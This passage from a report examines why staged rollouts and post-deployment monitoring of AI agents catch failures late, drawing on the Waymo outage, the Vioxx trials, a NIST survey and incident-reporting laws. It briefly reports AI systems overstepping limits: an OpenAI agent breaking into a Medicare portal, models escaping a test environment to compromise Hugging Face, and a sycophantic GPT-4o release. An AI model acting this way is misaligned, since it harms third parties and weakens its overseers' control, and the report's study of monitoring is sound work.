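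The failure was foreseeable, however. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith points out that he and a colleague had already called for emergency planning that covered overwhelmed remote assistants and cars that block the road. Waymo could have simulated the queue for remote assistance, which depends mainly on the number of cars, the rate of requests and the time each answer takes. It has now added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to tell the cars that a whole district has lost power.

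Waymo's account needs checking against others. At a hearing on 9 January, it treated the number of stops as confidential, and *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reports that its representative spoke of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. Three weeks later Waymo disclosed the number of stops, but the only effect on emergency services it mentioned was that first responders had moved two cars themselves. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have confused stops with cars. Some of the 1,593 stops had other causes too, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo declined to tell the city how many assistants it has for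 each car, so nobody outside the company can calculate how large an outage the service could now handle.

### Failures slower than the stage

A two-week stage cannot show a failure that takes three months to develop, however many people take part. Suppose the purchasing agent goes to 1% of customers at the start, 10% after two weeks, 50% after four and everyone after six. If its notes become unreliable after 13 weeks of use, the first customers will notice the problem seven weeks after everyone has received the agent.

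Staging still gives some warning in this case. The customers who joined last reach their thirteenth week six weeks after the first group, so the developer has six weeks to repair the notes of half its customers. This works only if the developer sorts failures by how long each customer has used the agent, because trouble among the first 1% would hardly show in a combined figure. To find the failure before the wide release, the developer would have to run the first stage for at least 13 weeks.

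A model may be close to retirement by the time a staged rollout reveals a slow failure. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and OpenAI (2026) announced that it would leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about six months later. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026 and was due to leave ChatGPT in October. A first stage of 13 weeks would take up half of such a service life. A failure that takes eight months to develop would not appear in ChatGPT while the model that started it was still there.

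An agent's work can continue after its model is replaced. When OpenAI was about to remove GPT-5.4 from its coding service Codex for users signed in with ChatGPT, it told them in its release notes (2026) to update any custom agents and scheduled tasks that used the model, and recommended GPT-5.6 Terra instead. After such a switch, an agent may continue from the old model's notes and half-finished work. Neither model's rollout would have tested the new model on work the old one had started, unless the developer made that a separate stage.

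Developers have some control over this. GPT-5.4 remained available through OpenAI's API, so a company that had built its agent on the API could keep the model it had tested. Quick replacement can also cause problems for users. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then brought it back after some paying customers said they needed more time to move their work. But a company that keeps an old model for its long record forgoes any improvements in the new one, possibly including fixes for known faults.

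### Who bears the risk

OpenAI argues that a company can learn some things only from use, and so favors gradual release, which it calls iterative deployment. In its account of the long-running model, it says that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behavior and that test conditions will never perfectly match real ones, so testing before release must be accompanied by limited access, close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. Failures found while few people have access become tests that the model must pass before more people get it. Bishop and colleagues partly agree. They call gradual deployment the only sure way to build up evidence that a system is safe enough, provided that somebody keeps the risk of each step acceptable.

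Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of driverless cars, rejects the bootstrapping argument. In his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he argues that using a record of accident-free testing to justify more testing exposes other road users to undue risk. He makes the same objection to arguments that a system is "probably perfect" and to the phased release of updates. He proposes building up the safety case instead, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. For the purchasing agent, that could mean explaining before each stage why it cannot overspend, for instance because the bank enforces the limit. Any event that contradicted the explanation would stop the rollout, even if it cost nobody anything.

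The two sides differ mainly over how confident a developer may be before the first run. In the bootstrapping calculation for a tenfold expansion, most of the final figure comes from that prior confidence. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini themselves warn in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024) that such assessments can be badly wrong, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the Fukushima nuclear plant. A prior of 90% would be hard to defend for a language model whose last version surprised its developer. Koopman's alternative doesn't remove the difficulty, because a safety case for an agent also rests on claims about suppliers and customers that nobody can check without some real use.

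A rollback restores the software but does not undo all of its effects. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results that its long-running model had published, but outsiders had already used them in their own work. Users of the sycophantic GPT-4o may have acted on its advice before the rollback, and the 40 minutes that the ambulance lost cannot be recovered. A staged rollout keeps such harm small only if the harm grows with the number of users. If a single run can do unacceptable damage, even the first stage is too risky.

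The people a staged rollout puts at risk have often not agreed to take part. By OpenAI's count, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week around the time of the GPT-4o update, which the company had not announced beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle. The patient waiting for an ambulance, unlike a Waymo passenger, had not chosen to be involved. Smith argues that first responders in San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidizing the development of driverless cars. A supplier's clerk who spends an afternoon sorting out an agent's duplicate orders is doing something similar for the agent's developer.

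Consent is easier to arrange for an agent than for a car. The developer can tell suppliers that they are dealing with a trial version, give them the number of a person to call, and promise to pay for mistakes. Some suppliers will behave differently because they know it is a test, so the results will be a little less like normal use. *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025) reports that Koopman and Missy Cummings, who directs a research center at George Mason University, want robotaxi operators to meet further permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. An operator would then have to show that it could cope with a large-scale failure before adding enough cars for one to happen.

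## What does monitoring after release catch, and how late?

Some failures take longer to develop than the stages of a staged rollout last, so they appear only after every customer has the purchasing agent. Post-deployment monitoring is the systematic observation of a system in real use to find failures and respond to them. It needs no stand-in for the bank or the suppliers, but it finds failures only after they have happened to somebody, often weeks later.

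The developer can collect four kinds of evidence. An action log records what the agent read, wrote and did, and when. The log is available immediately, but an order for the wrong seals looks much like any other order. User reports come from people who noticed a problem and chose to report it. Outcomes, such as whether the seals fitted the pumps, are the best evidence of whether the agent did its job, but they come late, and usually the customer has them rather than the developer. Companies write incident reports about serious failures for a regulator, a public database or the people affected, so these reports cover only failures that somebody has already recognized.

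### Four parts of the delay

The agent's note from day 2 gives a supplier's delivery time as 5 days instead of 15. The time until somebody understands what went wrong has four parts.

| Part of the delay | What happens (invented example) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| The failure develops | High stocks hide the wrong note until day 30, when the agent orders seals too late | 30 |
| A sign appears | The factory runs out of seals on day 37 | 7 |
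| Somebody notices | The storekeeper blames the supplier, and complains about the agent only after the third shortage, on day 65 | 28 |
| Somebody traces the cause | The developer works back through the log and finds the note on day 75 | 10 |

Monitoring can shorten only the last three parts. A program that compares each order with the supplier's actual delivery times would flag the late order on day 30, and a log that links every order to the notes behind it would speed up the tracing. The total might then fall from 75 days to a little over 30, but no lower, because the agent didn't place a late order until day 30.

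A developer who already knows that wrong notes lead to late orders can look for such notes from day 2 and correct them before they do damage. This prevents a known kind of failure but doesn't help the developer discover unknown kinds any sooner.

### Eighty-four days at a Medicare portal

The dates of a recent incident in Australia are unusually well documented. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, on 18 June 2026 (early morning on 19 June in Australia). This happened during an internal test at OpenAI, not in a customer's use of a product, but the delays are of the same kind.

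Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the later dates, from documents the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 55 days after the access, while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days later, on 10 September. The agency's staff saw the email on 11 September, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

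The agent broke in during a single run, and OpenAI presumably had records of that run from the start. Nearly all of the first 55 days was therefore a delay in noticing the breach, rather than time the failure took to develop. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI told the government it spent the next 29 days "validating and investigating the facts". For Services Australia, the delay in noticing lasted the whole period until 11 September. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

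Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that on 10 November the government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review but not its findings. Any answer the review reached is therefore not public.

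Storing logs is much cheaper than searching them. In the week before Kwon gave evidence to the Australian inquiry, OpenAI said it was using about 7,000 dedicated processors to search around 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. A developer that searches its logs only after a scandal will find old failures late, but few developers could afford to search on this scale all the time.

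### What practitioners find hard

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of the field, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The survey drew on three workshops and 87 papers and sorted monitoring into six categories. The examples in the last column apply these categories to the purchasing agent.

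| Category | What the monitoring should establish | A slow failure it might catch |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The share of late orders creeps up over several months |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | The agent's growing notes make each step slower and more expensive |
| Human factors | Whether the system is transparent to people and its output good | A manager gradually stops reading the orders she approves |
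| Security | Whether the system withstands attacks and misuse | A salesman learns which phrases make the agent accept a higher price |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and other rules | The agent keeps applying a tax rule that has changed |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system promotes human flourishing | Thousands of copies favor the same few suppliers, and smaller firms close |

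Several of the obstacles that Rao and colleagues collected lengthen a particular part of the delay. Scattered logs, for example, slow down tracing. The agent's reasoning may be on the developer's computers, the order in the supplier's system, the payment at the bank and the delivery in the customer's warehouse records. Somebody has to match all four to find out what happened to one bad order.

Problems take longer to notice when nobody knows the right answer. A developer can check a sum immediately, but can't check whether a supplier was a good choice until the parts have been in use for a while. Some measurements also need extra logging and a long observation period, which cost money before there are any results. User reports reveal only some of the problems. A workshop participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, and users who don't know they can report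 a problem won't report one.

Incident databases collect separate events, but as Rao and colleagues point out, a harm can be spread so thinly over thousands of people that none of them can observe it. For example, if an agent pays 1% too much for everything it buys, each customer's monthly spending still looks normal.

Rao and colleagues report what practitioners and researchers say is difficult. They don't measure how long failures go unnoticed, so a developer can't use their survey to estimate the delay.

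### How long a gradual decline stays hidden

A sudden fault is easy to see by comparison with the day before, but a slow one is hard to detect until it exceeds the ordinary variation between weeks. Suppose 2% of the agent's orders are faulty at first, and the share rises by a tenth of a percentage point each week. A customer with 100 orders a week normally has about two faulty ones. The customer sets an alarm at seven faulty orders a week, three standard deviations above normal, so that chance alone would trigger it only about once in four years. The alarm has a 50% chance of going off by week 18, when the fault rate has almost doubled.

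If the developer adds up the figures from 100 such customers, it normally sees about 200 faulty orders a week out of 10,000. An alarm set three standard deviations higher, at 243, will probably go off by week 4. Combining the data saves about three months, but only if somebody can see all 100 customers' figures. Both calculations also assume that people learn at once which orders were faulty. If they have to wait three weeks for the box, the alarm comes three weeks later.

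The choice of baseline also affects whether monitoring catches a slow decline. A program that compares each week with the same agent's previous month might never raise an alarm, because it would find a rise of only about a quarter of a percentage point, however long the decline had been going on. Rao and colleagues list how to set baselines and thresholds among the gaps in current practice.

### Was it the model or its users?

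OpenAI's data suggest that attributing an observed change in behavior to the latest release is often too simple. In their work on deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues measured how much the rates of misbehavior in real ChatGPT use varied from week to week within one release, and how much they changed from one release to the next. For the median category of misbehavior, the variation within a release was larger.

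The finding reverses above the 75th percentile, so the biggest changes still tended to come with a new model. OpenAI also revised the standing instructions and made other adjustments during a release, which caused some of the variation within it. Chance probably contributed too. The study's 1.3 million conversations come to about 40,000 a week. If the weekly rates come from that sample, a misbehavior with a rate of 10 in 100,000 would appear about four times a week, and chance alone would often move that count between two and six.

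A change in what people ask can also shift the rate, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model misbehaves in 50 of every 100,000 replies about homework and in 1 of every 100,000 other replies. If homework makes up 10% of its replies during the holidays, the overall rate is 5.9 per 100,000. If the share rises to 20% when school starts, the rate becomes 10.8. A developer that released a new model that week might mistakenly blame it for the increase.

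When a long-running agent starts making more errors, the age of each run is another possible cause. A rise in faulty orders in December could come from the season, from an update in November, or from notes the agent has been accumulating since September. If every customer started on 1 September, all runs are the same age on any given date, so no analysis of the logs can fully separate the effect of age from the effect of date. If customers started at different times, the developer can compare old and new runs in the same week, but the first customers may differ from later ones, for instance because they bought the agent to handle their most complicated orders.

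### The painkiller that doubled a common risk

Drug regulators have long dealt with harms that are easily mistaken for chance. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. Merck withdrew it worldwide on 30 September 2004 because a trial had linked it to heart attacks and strokes. By then, millions of people had taken it.

The trial, called APPROVe, was designed to test whether rofecoxib prevented polyps in the bowel. It randomly assigned about 2,600 people to take either the drug or a placebo for up to three years. In the rofecoxib group, 46 people had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event caused by a blood clot, compared with 26 in the placebo group. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 person-years in the trial, respectively.

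The 46 events would have proved little without the placebo group, because many of the participants were at an age when heart attacks are not unusual. A doctor who saw one of these patients could not tell whether the drug was responsible. Reports of individual cases work best when the harm is rare and distinctive, because a drug that doubles a common risk only adds cases of a kind doctors already see.

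In an earlier trial, VIGOR, patients who took rofecoxib had about four times as many heart attacks as patients who took another painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was harmful or naproxen was protective. Rofecoxib stayed on the market for almost four years after the results were published in 2000.

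How long the harm took to develop is still disputed. In the first full report of APPROVe, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2005, the researchers stated that the additional risk became apparent only after 18 months. The journal published a correction in 2006 because they had not used the statistical method they had described. With that method, the change in relative risk over time was no longer significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers withdrew the 18-month claim, and critics argued that the risk might have begun much earlier.

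The dispute is about whether the harm took 18 months to develop or was there from the start and took that long to notice. The two are hard to tell apart because there are few early events. At the trial's average rates, the first six months would have produced about ten events in one group and five in the other, a difference that chance could easily explain. Similarly, when an agent seems to go wrong after three months, the problem may have developed over that time or been there from the start, and which it was affects how long the next test has to be.

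### A placebo for an agent

Developers usually compare a new agent with the previous version, as in an A/B test. Like naproxen, the old version may have effects of its own. If both versions slowly fill their notes with errors, results in both groups decline together and the comparison doesn't show the decline.

A control group with human buyers would be closer to a placebo group. The developer could randomly choose which companies, or which product lines within a company, keep a human buyer for six months. This would show whether the agent does worse than human buyers over time. The two groups would not be fully separate if they shared suppliers, because a salesman who has learned to raise his first offer to the agent may try the same with people.

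To test whether accumulated state is the cause, the developer could pick half of the customers at random on day 60 and have their agents rebuild their notes from the original emails, while the other agents keep their existing notes. If the rebuilt agents then make fewer mistakes than the others, the old notes were probably the cause. If there is no difference, the developer could look at the season, the suppliers or the model. Rebuilding the notes may also discard useful knowledge that isn't in the emails.

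All of these groups have to last as long as the failure takes to develop. Staged rollouts tend to end them too early, since the group with the old version disappears on the day everybody gets the new one. A developer that suspects failures will appear after three months could instead leave a random 5% of customers on the old version for four or five months. Those customers would miss any improvements in the meantime, and would face more risk than the others if the new version turns out to be safer.

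### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed duties. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyze data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, broadly those involving death, breaches of fundamental rights, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious damage to health, property or the environment. A separate duty covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk.

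| Law | What the company must report, and how soon | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them, or sooner for deaths and the worst disruptions | From 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents "without undue delay" | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
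| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to the two later dates, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains. A high-risk system already in service on those dates falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An agent that slowly gets worse without being altered could therefore stay outside the rules. The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates* confirms that most enforcement powers started in August 2026.

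An agent that buys pump parts is unlikely to count as high-risk, and its ordinary failures would not count as serious incidents under any law in the table. The two state laws also apply only to developers of the most powerful models and focus on catastrophic risks. If the same fault cost 5,000 companies £2,000 each, the total loss would be £10 million, but probably none of these laws would require a report.

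Even large incidents may go unreported. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the AI Act required a report of this incident but may not require one for future incidents.

Australia has no such duty yet. The review after the Medicare incident recommended that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits. The government accepted the recommendation but has not made a rule or set a start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

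Reporting deadlines also do not shorten most of the delay, because they begin only when a company knows about the incident. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products, has some of the shortest deadlines. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to give an early warning within 24 hours. But Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the period starts once the manufacturer has made an initial assessment and is reasonably certain. If a 15-day deadline had applied to the Medicare incident from 12 August, the notice would have come on 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. With a 72-hour deadline, it would have come 26 days earlier. Neither would have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI found the incident, and a deadline might even give a company a reason not to look for incidents.

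### Who can see the data

The developer usually has the widest view of what its models do, but that view has gaps. Williams and colleagues left out conversations from business subscriptions, from the API and from users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so their figures on variation within a release are weak evidence about companies that run agents. Privacy law and contracts with business customers can also prevent developers from sharing logs. A developer that sells a model to other companies may not know how those companies use it unless they disclose it.

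The customer knows whether the seals arrived and fitted, but sees only its own agent. A supplier's clerk may be the first to notice that agents from six different companies are making the same mistake, but she has no logs and perhaps nobody to tell. Outside researchers can study public collections of conversations such as WildChat, but these don't include records of an agent working for a month.

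Regulators mostly see what companies report to them. California exempts the incident reports it receives from public records requests and will publish only anonymized summaries. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. The Commission has also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and AI researchers object that the Act's strictest duties depend on the companies' own declarations. They want the EU to develop the capacity to check those declarations itself.
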